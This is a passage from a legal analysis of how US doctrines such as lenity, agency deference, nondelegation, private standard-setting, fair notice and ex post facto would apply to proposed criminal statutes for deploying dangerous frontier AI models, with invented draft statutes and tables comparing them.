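Which code a legislature puts the offence in may also matter. Section 4 applies only to California's Penal Code, and SB 53 is in the Business and Professions Code. If the legislature placed an AI felony there, section 4 would not directly govern it. New York mostly avoids this problem because section 5.05 of its Penal Law generally extends that law's rules to offences defined elsewhere. The vagueness doctrine and *Bouie* apply in both states wherever the offence is placed, because both come from the federal Constitution.

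### When an agency interprets the crime

An agency that enforces a law with criminal penalties may favour a broad reading when lenity would favour a narrow one. For many years, courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law under the *Chevron* doctrine. The Endangered Species Act, for example, makes it illegal to "harm" protected animals, and a regulation defined harm to include destroying their habitat in ways that kill or injure them. Landowners and timber interests argued that lenity required a narrower definition because some violations were crimes.

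The Supreme Court upheld the regulation in *Babbitt v. Sweet Home* (1995). It explained in a footnote that lenity does not govern every facial challenge to a regulation just because the statute allows prosecutions. It added that this regulation had existed for two decades and gave fair warning.

Scalia objected to this approach when the Court declined to hear *Whitman v. United States* (2014), an insider-trading case. In a statement that Thomas joined, he warned that deference would let agencies create crimes by choosing the broadest reading of an unclear law. He thought this replaced lenity with "a doctrine of severity", a phrase quoted in the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Lenity After Loper Bright* (2026).

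*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) largely removed the conflict by overruling *Chevron*. Courts must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still find an agency's reasoning persuasive. If an AI regulator announced that "deploys" included internal use, a court would not have to agree. The result could differ if the legislature had validly given the regulator power to define the term.

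A decision from the same month shows how this can protect people when an agency changes its position. The federal firearms bureau had long treated many bump stocks, which let a semi-automatic rifle fire much faster, as legal. In 2018 it reclassified them as machine guns, which it is generally a crime to possess. Michael Cargill surrendered two bump stocks and sued.

The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers' brief in *Garland v. Cargill* (2024) urged the Supreme Court to decide the case by lenity, but the Court ruled for Cargill without needing it. The majority held that a rifle with a bump stock does not fire more than one shot "by a single function of the trigger", as the statute requires, so the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives had exceeded its authority. An AI regulator that reinterpreted a precise term could lose in the same way. A court would find less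 guidance in the statute for a term like "unreasonable risk", which has no comparable mechanical test.

Deference may survive in sentencing. Kendrick Beaird pleaded guilty to illegally possessing a gun, and the judge used a higher sentencing range because the gun had a 17-round magazine. The federal sentencing guidelines do not define a "large capacity magazine", so the judge relied on the official commentary of the commission that writes them. According to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Taps Ex-Alito Clerk To Defend Sentencing Deference* (2026), the Justice Department agreed with Beaird that the 1993 rule on deferring to this commentary was out of date, and the Court appointed a private lawyer to defend the rule.

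At the argument on 13 October 2026, the justices seemed sceptical of ending this deference, and some worried that thousands of prisoners would ask for new sentences, according to Law360's *Justices Wary Of Weakening Sentencing Commentary*. Law360's *Could A Criminal Sentencing Case Upend Loper Bright?* reports that Gorsuch feared keeping it would leave a "pretty big hole" in the Court's rejection of deference. If this deference survives, the commission's commentary could lengthen a convicted developer's sentence, even though no agency could widen the crime by interpreting it.

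Courts that exercise independent judgment do not always favour defendants. In *Rutherford v. United States*, decided in spring 2026, the Supreme Court rejected a commission policy that would have let some prisoners seek early release, because the policy conflicted with the statute. By the same reasoning, an AI company could lose even if a regulator had said that internal use was not deployment. If a court read the law more broadly than the regulator did, the company would have to argue that the regulator's statement had misled it.

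## Letting regulators or private bodies set the threshold

After *Loper Bright*, an AI regulator cannot widen a crime by reinterpreting the statute, but Congress can still authorize it to define part of the crime. In many federal offences, Congress makes it a crime to break an agency's rules and sets the punishment, while the agency decides what the rules forbid. The Supreme Court accepted this arrangement in *Loving v. United States* (1996), as long as the rules stay within the field that the statute covers.

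Having another body set the threshold can cure vagueness. In *Cohen Grocery*, the Supreme Court struck down a ban on "unreasonable" charges because it gave sellers no standard to follow. During the Second World War, Congress instead told an administrator to set maximum prices that were "fair and equitable", and made it a crime to charge more. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Court upheld a conviction for selling beef above the maximum price. "Fair and equitable" is no more exact than "unreasonable", but only the administrator had to apply those words, and sellers just had to keep to the prices he set.

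A regulator could turn "unreasonable risk" into a number or a list in the same way. A defendant could then object instead that an unelected official had decided what people can go to prison for.

### Sheep and designer drugs

Pierre Grimaud grazed sheep in a California forest reserve without the permit that the Secretary of Agriculture's rules required. Congress had not required a permit itself. It had told the Secretary to regulate the use of the reserves and preserve them from destruction, and had set a penalty of up to $500 or 12 months in prison for breaking his rules.

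The Supreme Court first split evenly on the case, then heard a second argument and ruled unanimously for the government in *United States v. Grimaud* (1911). The justices reasoned that each reserve had its own local conditions and that Congress could leave an official to deal with them. The Secretary could not make rules for any purpose he liked, and Congress itself had imposed the punishment.

*Touby v. United States* (1991) concerned a more serious crime and a more carefully written statute. Chemists were altering illegal drugs slightly so that the new versions were not on the federal list of controlled substances. Adding a drug to the list took six to twelve months, and by then dealers could have moved on to another. In 1984 Congress let the attorney general list a drug temporarily, by a quicker route:

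1. Publish a notice at least 30 days beforehand, inform the Secretary of Health and Human Services and consider any comments the Secretary makes.
2. Consider the drug's history and current pattern of abuse, the scope, duration and significance of that abuse, and the risk to public health.
3. Find that listing the drug is necessary "to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety".
4. Find that it has a high potential for abuse, no accepted medical use and no accepted safety under medical supervision.

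The listing lasted a year and could be extended by six months. Prosecutors used it to charge Daniel and Lyrissa Touby with making a stimulant called Euphoria.

The Toubys argued that Congress must give an agency more than an intelligible principle when people can be imprisoned for breaking the agency's rules. The Court admitted that its earlier cases were unclear, but did not decide the question. It held that the drug law would pass even a stricter test, because its requirements meaningfully limited the attorney general's power to define a crime. The Court also rejected the complaint that the attorney general, as the country's chief prosecutor, should not define crimes, because the separation of powers divides work between the branches of government, not between officials in one branch.

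The statute barred court review of a temporary listing, but the Court read it to let a defendant challenge the listing at trial. Justice Thurgood Marshall, joined by Justice Harry Blackmun, thought this protection essential.

### The tests in *Gundy* and *Consumers' Research*

The Supreme Court came closest to adopting the stricter approach in *Gundy v. United States* (2019). A 2006 law required sex offenders to register or face up to ten years in prison, and it left the attorney general to "specify the applicability" of the requirement to people convicted before the law passed. Herman Gundy, one of about half a million such people, failed to register, and the Court upheld his conviction five to three.

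Justice Kagan, writing for four of the five, read the statute in light of its purpose to require the attorney general to register all earlier offenders as soon as feasible. That left him to decide little more than timing, so the statute easily met the intelligible-principle test. Justice Alito supplied the fifth vote but said he would support reconsidering the test if a majority wanted to.

Justice Gorsuch, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Thomas, thought the attorney general could register all, some or none of the earlier offenders. He proposed a stricter test, under which Congress must make the policy decisions about private conduct but may leave the executive to "fill up the details" or to find a fact on which the rule depends. Congress has more freedom where the president already holds power under the Constitution, as in foreign affairs. Under this test, an AI regulator could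 decide whether a model has a capability that Congress has banned, but not how dangerous a model may be.

The Supreme Court had another chance to tighten the doctrine in 2025, in the civil case *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, but kept the intelligible-principle test. Telephone and internet companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for rural areas, poorer households, schools and libraries. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the charge, and the challengers argued that Congress should have set a rate or a cap. The Court rejected that argument. Under the test, Congress must make clear "the general policy" an agency has to pursue and "the boundaries of [its] delegated authority". The vote was 6–3, according to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research*. Roberts, who had joined Gorsuch's dissent in *Gundy*, joined Kagan's majority.

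The decision makes it unlikely that the Court will soon adopt Gorsuch's test for every kind of law, but it does not settle what Congress must do when prison is at stake. The majority repeated an older principle that an agency with more power needs more guidance. Gorsuch relied on the same principle in dissent, treating the charge as a tax and arguing that so important a power needed firmer limits. An analysis on Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, suggests that lower courts may develop this idea further. Cases about the power to define a felony would be an obvious place to do so.

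### A dirt bike without a taillight

One night in May 2021, rangers from the Bureau of Land Management tried to stop a group of motorcyclists riding without lights on federal land near Reno, Nevada. The rangers said Gregory Pheasant refused to stop, sprayed them with dirt and rocks from his back wheel, and rode off. A grand jury charged him with assault, resisting arrest or a citation, and riding at night without a taillight.

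The Secretary of the Interior issued the taillight rule under a 1976 statute that tells the Secretary to regulate the "management, use, and protection" of public lands. The statute punishes knowing and wilful violations of those regulations with up to a year in prison and a $1,000 fine. The Bureau of Land Management manages about a tenth of the land in the United States. A federal judge in Nevada dismissed the whole indictment, partly because he thought Congress had given the Secretary no real guidance. The government appealed only the dismissal of the taillight charge.

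The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed. In *USA v. Pheasant*, Judge Eric Miller (2025) found enough guidance in the rest of the statute, which requires the Secretary to balance uses such as recreation, timber and mining and to keep the land productive. He noted that the Supreme Court has struck down only two statutes for delegating too much power, both in 1935, and has upheld standards as loose as the "public interest". The Ninth Circuit also held for the first time that the ordinary test for delegation applies to rules backed by criminal penalties.

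The full court declined to rehear the case in October 2025, over two dissents. Pheasant then asked the Supreme Court to hear it. The government waived its right to respond, but the justices asked it to respond anyway, according to the Supreme Court docket, *Gregory W. Pheasant, Petitioner v. United States* (2026). They declined to hear the case on 7 December 2026 (Naham, 2026, *Gorsuch alarmed by 'shift' in 'criminal lawmaking' power to presidency, expresses 'regret'*). In June, they had also declined to hear a civil case about limits on refrigerants, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Skips Challenge to Federal Agency Power* (2026).

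Only Gorsuch recorded a dissent in Pheasant's case. Raw Story's *Rogue Trump justice turns on colleagues over president's power to make crimes* (2026) quotes him asking who could "intelligibly say" whether a taillight rule falls within so broad a mandate. He has a point, because a duty to manage land sustainably gives almost no guidance on motorcycle lights.

A court does not endorse a ruling by declining to review it, and Pheasant can raise the question again if a jury convicts him. For now, Miller's decision binds federal trial courts in California.

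### Whether prison calls for a stricter rule

Judge Patrick Bumatay, dissenting in the Ninth Circuit's *USA v. Pheasant* (2025), argued that Congress must define both the forbidden act and the penalty, and that the executive may choose only the objects the ban covers. An 1817 law, for example, made it a crime to cut timber on land reserved for the navy and let the Navy Secretary choose the land. Bumatay found no founding-era federal law that let officials define criminal acts broadly, apart from one for the western territories, and dated the practice to 1897. The public-lands act at issue in the case fails his test because Congress named no forbidden act.

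Judge Lawrence VanDyke relied more on precedent. Courts already demand more clarity from criminal laws under the vagueness doctrine and read them narrowly under the rule of lenity, so he thought it odd to treat criminal and civil delegations alike. He also noted that the Supreme Court has expressly applied the ordinary test to taxes but has left the question open for crimes.

VanDyke proposed a three-part test for whether Congress has meaningfully constrained the agency. Gorsuch drew a similar test from *Touby* in 2015, as an appeals judge. Congress must set a clear general rule, the rule must depend on a fact that the executive finds, and the statute must supply criteria for finding it.

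Miller answered that a prison penalty does not change what kind of power an agency uses. The doctrine stops Congress from giving away its lawmaking power, and a rule about taillights is equally legislative whether the penalty is a fine or prison. He added that Congress, not the bureau, had made it a crime to break the rules. This is correct but proves little, since by the same reasoning Congress could pass a one-line statute making it a crime to disobey any federal regulation.

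The Justice Department's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Sauer, Duva and Lee, 2026) gives examples of agency decisions that determine who is a criminal. Immigration officials choose where people may lawfully enter the country, and the Drug Enforcement Administration adds drugs to the controlled list. Both powers would probably be upheld even under a stricter rule, because Congress named the forbidden act in each case, and the Supreme Court already tested the temporary drug listings against a higher standard in *Touby*.

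A stronger argument against the stricter rule is that it could make criminal law less clear. If Congress cannot let a regulator set a danger threshold, it may write "unreasonable risk" into the statute and leave the threshold to prosecutors and juries, who decide after the event. Justice Thomas suggested in *Dimaya* that the vagueness doctrine may be a way of enforcing the limits on delegation. If so, both approaches delegate, and a court that strikes down a regulator's published limit but accepts the phrase "unreasonable risk" is rejecting the more accountable one.

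The dissenters' best answer is that a president who controls both the regulator and the prosecutors can write a rule with a particular company in mind and then charge that company. Publishing the rule first gives the company notice but does not make the choice of target fair. Congress could easily require the regulator to support its rules with findings and evidence, which would make such a rule harder to defend in court. Anyone drafting an AI felony statute has good reason to meet the stricter test, even though no court now requires it.

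### Two drafts for an AI regulator

Both drafts below are invented. They use New York's June 2025 definition of critical harm. The open draft leaves almost everything to the regulator:

> Whoever knowingly deploys a frontier model that the regulator has banned as too dangerous commits a felony.

The detailed draft follows the drug law in *Touby*:

> The regulator may ban the deployment of frontier models with a stated capability if it finds that the capability would substantially help someone to cause critical harm, or would let the model cause it, and that no available safeguard reliably prevents this. It must consider test results, the skill a user would need, recorded attempts at misuse, help available from other sources, and the benefits people would lose. It must publish its evidence, allow 60 days for comment, and answer the main objections. A ban ends after two years unless the regulator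 renews it by the same procedure. Anyone who knowingly deploys a banned model faces up to five years in prison.

| Test | Open draft | Detailed draft |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligible principle, the current federal test | Probably survives | Survives easily |
| Meaningful constraint, drawn from *Touby* | Fails, because it requires no findings or criteria | Probably survives |
| Gorsuch's dissent in *Gundy* | Fails, because the regulator makes the policy | Uncertain |
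| Bumatay's rule | Names the act but no maximum penalty | Probably survives |

The open draft might survive the current test because "too dangerous" is about as informative as the "public interest", and a court would also look at the act's purpose and definitions. But the government would be relying on cases with much lighter penalties, since Grimaud and Pheasant each faced at most a year in prison. If acceptable discretion shrinks as an agency's power grows, a court would have reason to require more guidance in a felony statute than the Court required in *Grimaud*.

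Bumatay's rule is less protective than it first appears. If Congress added a maximum sentence to the open draft, the law would name an act (deploying a model) and leave the regulator to choose the objects (which models), much as the Navy Secretary chose the timberland. But Bumatay also cites the Alien Friends Act of 1798 as a warning. That act let the president deport any foreigner he judged "dangerous to the peace and safety of the United States" and made it a crime for them to return. Although the crime was clearly defined, James Madison objected because one man's judgment of danger determined who could commit it. A power to ban any model that seems too dangerous is open to the same objection.

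The detailed draft would be the hardest to defend under Gorsuch's *Gundy* test. A regulator can determine as a matter of fact whether a model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, but deciding whether its help is "substantial" is partly a policy judgment. The instruction to consider lost benefits adds to the problem, because the regulator would have to decide how much danger is acceptable for the convenience of a given number of users. A longer list of factors does not always constrain an agency more. Congress could delete the benefits factor or specify a measurable level of help, such as a doubling of novices' success rate in a specified kind of trial.

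Models also differ from drugs in the evidence a regulator would have. In *Touby*, the attorney general looked at a history of actual abuse. An AI regulator that waited for such a history might act too late, so its findings would often be forecasts, which are harder for a court to check. The two-year limit helps because it makes the regulator look again once there is more evidence. As in *Touby*, a defendant should also be able to argue at trial that the regulator never had the evidence it claimed.

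### Sending the definition back to Congress

Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938 restricts changes to its definition more than either draft does. According to Congress Docket's summary, the Secretary of Energy may propose by rule to replace the 10^26 threshold with a different definition, but Congress must approve the change. If both chambers pass the approval and the president signs it, the new definition is an ordinary act of Congress, and the Secretary's role is only advisory. The new definition would then satisfy every test in the table.

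Congress has to give its approval by passing a law, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot change people's legal rights by a vote that bypasses the president. This would be slow, since Congress would have to legislate again each time the technology made the definition outdated.

The Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) gives the Secretary more freedom elsewhere. Developers must join a federal testing programme and hand over the materials the Secretary needs, which may include code, training data and model weights. Nobody may deploy a covered system without doing so, and the fine is at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum. But the deployment ban depends on taking part, not on passing the tests, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a system after a terrible result. The Secretary therefore never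 decides how much danger is too much. This avoids the hardest delegation question but also removes much of the protection.

The FRONTIER Act would let an official at the Commerce Department raise its 10^26 threshold, but not lower it, without a vote in Congress. The official must aim to cover the models that present catastrophic risk and no others, taking account of advances in algorithms and hardware. A change takes effect at least 180 days after publication. Raising the threshold frees developers from duties and cannot make anyone newly guilty, so a defendant would have little basis to object. But lowering it would be more useful, because better algorithms make models below the threshold more dangerous over time.

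### When a private body decides

Courts are more suspicious when the power goes to someone outside government. A 1935 law let the producers of two-thirds of the country's coal and the representatives of most of its miners jointly set maximum working hours for the whole industry. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because companies could bind competitors with opposing interests. Congress then passed a new law that let boards of producers propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld that law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940).

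If an association of the largest AI companies could set the threshold for a felony, it would have the power the Court condemned in *Carter Coal*. It could choose a safety test that its members passed easily and a new competitor could not afford. If the association only drafted a threshold for a regulator to accept or change, the arrangement would be closer to the one the Court upheld in *Sunshine Anthracite*.

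Litigation over horse racing shows how much control a regulator needs over rules drafted by a private body. In 2020 Congress put a private non-profit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, in charge of drafting national rules on doping and track safety. The Federal Trade Commission could only check whether the rules were consistent with the statute, and in 2022 the Fifth Circuit held that this gave the commission too little control. Congress then let the commission "abrogate, add to, and modify" the rules. The Sixth Circuit upheld the amended law in 2023, and the Eighth Circuit refused to block it in 2024. The Fifth Circuit accepted the new rule-making arrangement but objected that the Authority could still investigate and sue people largely on its own.

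The Supreme Court vacated all three rulings on 30 June 2025. In its *Order List* (2025), it sent the Sixth Circuit's case back for reconsideration in light of *Consumers' Research*, and it did the same with the other two. Such an order does not mean that a ruling was wrong, and each court remained free to reach the same result again.

*Consumers' Research* involved a private company that estimated how much money the telecommunications fund would need. The challengers argued that the company was in effect setting the charge. The majority disagreed because the company gave only non-binding advice and the FCC was "in control", since it reviewed the estimates, turned them into a charge and issued it. Justice Jackson doubted that the Constitution contains any separate rule against private delegation. Even under the majority's more cautious approach, a private body can do most of the technical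 work if a public official makes the decision.

### Licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create independent verification organisations to assess the largest developers. A verifier would assess a developer's safety framework, governance and safeguards using the bill's test, which weighs benefits against risks.

Each applicant for a licence proposes its own benchmarks and methods. To grant the licence, the Commerce Department official must find that every element of the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry. The official must revoke the licence if, for example, advances in technology make the methods obsolete, or if models the organisation verified fall short and it had not warned of the problem. Expert panels may advise on licences, the kind of help the Court approved in *Consumers' Research*.

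The independence requirement avoids the main problem in *Carter Coal*, since a developer's rivals would not be judging it. But if Congress made it a felony to deploy a model without a favourable verdict, criminal liability would rest on a decision the official had not made. The official would have approved the verifier's method but not its verdict on that model, whereas the FCC adopted each charge itself. Two licensed verifiers with different benchmarks could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, so whether a developer was a criminal might depend on which one it had hired.

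Congress could avoid the problem by treating the verifier's report as advice. The official would decide whether the model may go on sale, give reasons, and remain free to reject the report. This would require more government staff, which licensed verifiers are partly meant to avoid, but the extra expense is justified when the offence is a felony.

### Standards that protect

An outside standard raises fewer concerns if it only protects companies that follow it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced as SB 3444, would shield developers from liability for critical harms that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, a developer must publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, and must have followed the protocol before release.

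A developer with a similar protocol can also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the European Union's AI Act, which provides for codes of practice. It would also qualify by agreeing to give a US federal agency access to its models for testing.

European officials would therefore help to decide who is protected in Illinois, and they could change their requirements without asking the state. But nobody in Illinois would become liable merely by ignoring those requirements. A developer could still use one of the other routes to protection, or defend itself under the ordinary law. Victims of a disaster would have the most reason to object, because they might lose a claim if a company had signed a European code.

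If Illinois made it a felony to deploy a model in breach of the European requirements, a foreign body whose members Illinois voters could not remove would define the crime. The state could reduce the problem by adopting one fixed version of the requirements, because its legislators could then read what they were voting for.

The distinction between creating guilt and offering protection can also be artificial. A statute might ban every frontier model except those that a private laboratory has certified. The certificate looks like protection, but releasing a model without one is a crime, so the laboratory decides who is guilty. Bumatay accepts a 1793 law that banned unlicensed trade with Native American tribes, because officials were only granting exceptions to a ban that Congress had written. However, those officials worked for the government, and a private laboratory is not accountable to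 voters.

A vague crime can also, less obviously, turn a standard that the legislature called optional into law in practice. If nobody knows what "unreasonable risk" means, but companies that meet a certain standard are protected from prosecution, lawyers will advise every client to meet it. A prosecutor would still have to prove unreasonable risk, so a company that refused to follow the standard could win at trial, but few companies would want to risk one.

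### New York and California

State constitutions place their own limits on state crimes. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court threw out a public health council's ban on smoking in many indoor places. The council had general authority over public health, but the court held that the council had made law instead of carrying it out. The council had weighed health against business interests and exempted bars without guidance from the legislature, which had repeatedly tried and failed to agree on a ban of its own. Writing the rules also took little expertise in health.

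That reasoning would be a problem for an AI regulator in New York that relied on a general duty to promote safety. The legislature removed the deployment ban from the RAISE Act, and a regulator that restored it by rule would be making a choice the legislature had declined to make. The regulator could, however, make a stronger argument from technical expertise than the health council could. A statute like the detailed draft would largely avoid the problem because it would expressly authorise the ban.

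California's courts look for a basic policy decision by the legislature and for safeguards against abuse. In *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), the California Supreme Court considered a proposal to pay firefighters in the city of Alhambra at least the average of what the city and county of Los Angeles paid theirs. It found no improper delegation, even though outsiders would set the figures. Alhambra's lawmakers would have made the basic decision that pay should keep up with Los Angeles, and Los Angeles did not want to overpay its own firefighters. A California felony tied to European AI requirements would have a weaker safeguard. European regulators also have some reason to avoid rules that are too strict, but they have no particular reason to consider whether a breach deserves a prison sentence in California.

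## Whether developers can know a threshold set outside the statute

Even when a legislature has validly let a regulator set a danger threshold, a developer charged with crossing it may argue that she had never heard of it, or that it changed too late for her to respond. The definition of the crime is spread across a statute, a regulation and perhaps a technical document that a private body sells. Fair notice depends on whether she could have found and read all of them before she released the model.

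### Published rules and ignorance of them

Federal agencies publish their rules in the *Federal Register*, a daily government journal, and publication there normally counts as notice to everyone a rule affects. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), Idaho farmers lost their wheat to drought after a local committee had assured them that federal insurance covered it, but a published regulation excluded wheat resown on winter-wheat land. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that the regulation bound the farmers even though they did not know about it.

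The Court took a similar view in a criminal case, *United States v. International Minerals & Chemical Corp.* (1971). Prosecutors accused the company of shipping sulphuric and hydrofluosilicic acid without writing "Corrosive Liquid" on the shipping papers. The statute, a later version of the one in *Boyce*, punished anyone who "knowingly violates" the regulations. The Court held that prosecutors had to prove the company knew what it was shipping, but not that it knew about the regulation. A shipper who honestly thought he was sending distilled water would be innocent.

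The majority reasoned that dangerous products are so likely to be regulated that anyone who handles them "must be presumed to be aware of the regulation". It thought the same presumption might be unfair to people who handle pencils or dental floss. Three justices dissented, partly out of concern for the casual shipper who has never dealt with the rules.

A frontier developer is more like the acid company than the casual shipper, because legislators have argued publicly about AI rules for years. The presumption of knowledge would be weaker against a student who posts a modified copy of someone else's model online. It also covers only knowledge that a rule exists, so it doesn't make an unclear rule clearer.

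Ignorance of the law can be a defence when the crime is a failure to act. Los Angeles required people with felony convictions to register with the police if they stayed in the city for more than five days. Virginia Lambert, who had a forgery conviction, had lived there for more than seven years without registering. In *Lambert v. California* (1957), the Supreme Court reversed her conviction for failing to register because nothing about living in a city would prompt someone to ask whether they had to. The state had to show that she knew, or probably knew, of the duty. Justice Felix Frankfurter predicted in dissent that the decision would remain an isolated exception, and courts have applied it narrowly.

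*Lambert* might protect someone who hosted a model lawfully and failed to take it down when a regulator lowered the threshold. It would hardly help a large company whose lawyers follow AI regulation.

If an agency does not publish a rule that it was required to publish, it cannot enforce the rule against someone who lacked actual and timely notice of its terms. Agencies must also normally publish a new rule at least 30 days before it takes effect, unless they have good cause to act sooner. An AI regulator facing an emergency would probably claim good cause, and a developer might then have only hours to learn about a new felony before it takes effect.

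### Standards that the law only cites

Instead of writing out its safety test in full, a regulator can make an outside document part of the law by citing it, which is called incorporation by reference. Federal agencies need approval from the Director of the Federal Register to do this, under title 1, part 51 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The document must be "reasonably available" to the people it affects and usable by them. The agency has to identify the edition, summarise the document, and explain how people can get it.

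Approval covers only that edition, so if the publisher revises the document, the law stays the same until the agency amends its regulation. This gives developers a fixed text to follow, but it can leave the law badly out of date. The fast progress on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that an edition of a safety test might stop being useful within months.

Part 51 governs federal agencies, so it would not stop Congress or a state legislature from writing "the latest edition" or "as amended" into a statute. The legal limit would then change whenever the publisher posted a new edition. Besides raising the delegation problem, this would require developers to watch a private organisation's website to find out what was a crime.

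Many technical standards are also expensive or hard to copy. In 2014 the Office of the Federal Register declined to require free online access to every standard that agencies incorporate. Readers can inspect a copy at the Office, but that is little use to small developers who are far away. Some publishers offer free read-only versions online.

*ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org* (2023) made it easier to access standards that have become law. Three organisations, including a fire-safety association, sued the non-profit Public.Resource.Org for copyright infringement after it posted their standards. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that free, non-commercial posting of standards that had become law was fair use. It did not decide whether such standards lose their copyright, and its ruling does not require anyone to post them.

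A company that spends $100 million on training can afford to buy a standard, so a court would probably find that it had reasonable access. A price of several hundred dollars is harder to defend if the crime applies to "whoever" deploys a model. If a legislature makes breaking a standard punishable by prison, it can afford to pay the publisher to make the standard free.

### A test that changes before release

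The ban on ex post facto laws prevents legislatures from making an act criminal after someone has done it. The ban may also apply to agencies. In *Peugh v. United States* (2013), the Supreme Court applied it to sentencing guidelines written by a commission, even though judges did not have to follow them.

For AI, the result often depends on which act is the crime. Suppose a regulation bans the deployment of any frontier model that scores 60 or more on edition 1 of a virus test. On 1 March a company finishes training a model that scores 55. On 1 June the test's publisher releases edition 2, which gives models better tools, and the same model scores 70. The regulator adopts edition 2 from 1 July.

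| What the company does | Can the regulation punish it? |
|---|---|
| Releases the model online on 15 June, then withdraws it on 30 June | No, because edition 1 still set the limit |
| Releases the model on 15 July | Yes, because the deployment came after the change |
| Releases it on 15 June and still offers it in August | Yes, if "deploy" includes continuing to provide access |
| Publishes the weights on 15 June and does nothing more | Probably not, because its only act came before the change |

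The company in the second row may have spent a great deal training a model it can no longer sell, but its punishment is not retroactive, because it could have kept the model off the market. The third row follows the reasoning of *Samuels v. McCurdy* (1925), in which the Supreme Court held that Georgia could act against a man for continuing to possess alcohol he had bought legally before the state banned possessing it.

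The change of edition would matter more if the law punished training or possession, as S. 5493 would. The government could not punish the company for training the model before 1 July, but it could punish further training or possession after that date. A fair transition rule would give the company time to delete the model or move it to a secure facility.

If the regulation referred to "the latest edition", the limit would have changed on 1 June. The release on 15 June would be a crime, and the ex post facto ban would not help the company because the change came before the release. The company would have to argue that it had no fair notice of a change the publisher made on its website two weeks earlier.

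Suppose instead that the regulation banned a capability, by forbidding deployment of a model that "can guide a novice through making a virus", and the new July test showed that the model could already do this on 15 June. The law would not have changed, so prosecutors could use the test as evidence of what the model could do in June. The developer would have to rely on the mental-state requirement, by showing that she neither knew about the ability nor consciously disregarded the danger.

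### Unclear rules and changed positions

A developer can read every document and still not understand what the agency means. General Electric dismantled electrical transformers containing PCBs, a group of toxic chemicals, at a plant in Georgia. Federal rules required companies to rinse out the transformers with solvent and dispose of the contaminated solvent, usually by burning it. General Electric first distilled the solvent to reuse some and burn the rest. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) considered this a violation and fined the company $25,000.

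In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., accepted the agency's reading of its rules but cancelled the fine because General Electric's different reading was also reasonable. Under the court's test, a company acting in good faith must be able to identify with "ascertainable certainty" what the agency expects by reading its regulations and other public statements. The court also treated disagreement within an agency about what a rule means as a sign that the rule does not give fair notice.

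The judges separated what a rule means from whether an agency may punish someone who misread it. If a court accepted an AI regulator's reading of a rule, the regulator could apply it to future releases but could still be barred from penalizing a developer for an earlier one. The case involved a modest civil fine, and a developer facing prison would have an even stronger claim to protection from punishment for misreading a rule.

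Regulated parties can also lose fair notice when an agency changes its policy. The FCC, which also regulates broadcasting, had long treated a single fleeting swear word on television as too minor to punish. It announced a stricter policy in 2004 and applied it to earlier broadcasts, including two awards shows on Fox. It also fined ABC stations about $1.24 million for a 2003 episode of a police drama that briefly showed a woman's naked body.

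In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside the commission's findings because the broadcasters had not had fair notice. The commission had not fined Fox and had promised not to hold the finding against it later, but the Court would not rely on that promise. The commission could still revise its policy.

Suppose an AI regulator tells companies for two years that identity checks on users are an adequate safeguard, then announces that they are not. *Fox* suggests that the regulator could not punish companies for releasing models in reliance on the old position. A company that kept offering its model after the announcement would have a weaker argument, especially if the regulator had given it reasonable time to add another safeguard.

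### The 2025 order on regulatory crimes

Nobody has a complete count of federal regulations that carry criminal penalties. President Trump responded to this problem on 9 May 2025 with Executive Order 14294, *Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations*, which discourages criminal enforcement of regulations, especially when the offence requires no guilty state of mind. Under the order, prosecution is most appropriate for people who know, or can be presumed to know, what a rule forbids and choose to break it, causing or risking substantial public harm.

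The president ordered agencies to list, within a year, the criminal offences they enforce under regulations, with the penalties and required mental state for each. Agencies must publish the lists and update them annually, and the order strongly discourages prosecution for an unlisted offence. New rules should identify any criminal penalties and the mental state prosecutors must prove. Agencies must also consider adopting a default mental-state requirement for rules that have none.

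The first steps were mostly policy statements. In the summer of 2025, agencies including the Department of Labor and the Securities and Exchange Commission published factors for deciding when to refer a case to prosecutors. The factors closely follow the president's order and include the harm or risk, the potential gain, the accused's specialist knowledge, and evidence that the accused knew the conduct was generally unlawful. The fuller lists were due in May 2026.

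A public list would make an AI felony easier to find, and stating the required mental state would settle an argument like the one in *International Minerals*. But these policies give defendants no enforceable rights, and a later president could revoke them. The order also exempts the enforcement of national-security rules, which might well include limits on AI models that help people make weapons. The referral factors would not help a frontier developer much either, because it has specialist knowledge and the alleged risk would be enormous.

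### Limits that the government cannot publish

A test of whether a model can help build a nuclear weapon may contain information that would help someone build one. Publishing the questions would also let developers train a model to pass the test without removing the underlying knowledge. In its June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed letting developers redact safety documents when disclosure would materially compromise national security. Governments would have similar reasons to keep parts of a test secret.

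Keeping a test's questions secret is easier to justify than keeping the rule secret. Student drivers know they must stop at a red light even though they have not seen the exam. A regulator could publish which ability is forbidden, how much help from a model counts, and the passing score, while keeping the dangerous questions in a secure laboratory. Developers would know what the test measures but might not be able to predict their model's score, so the regulator would also need to test a model on request before release.

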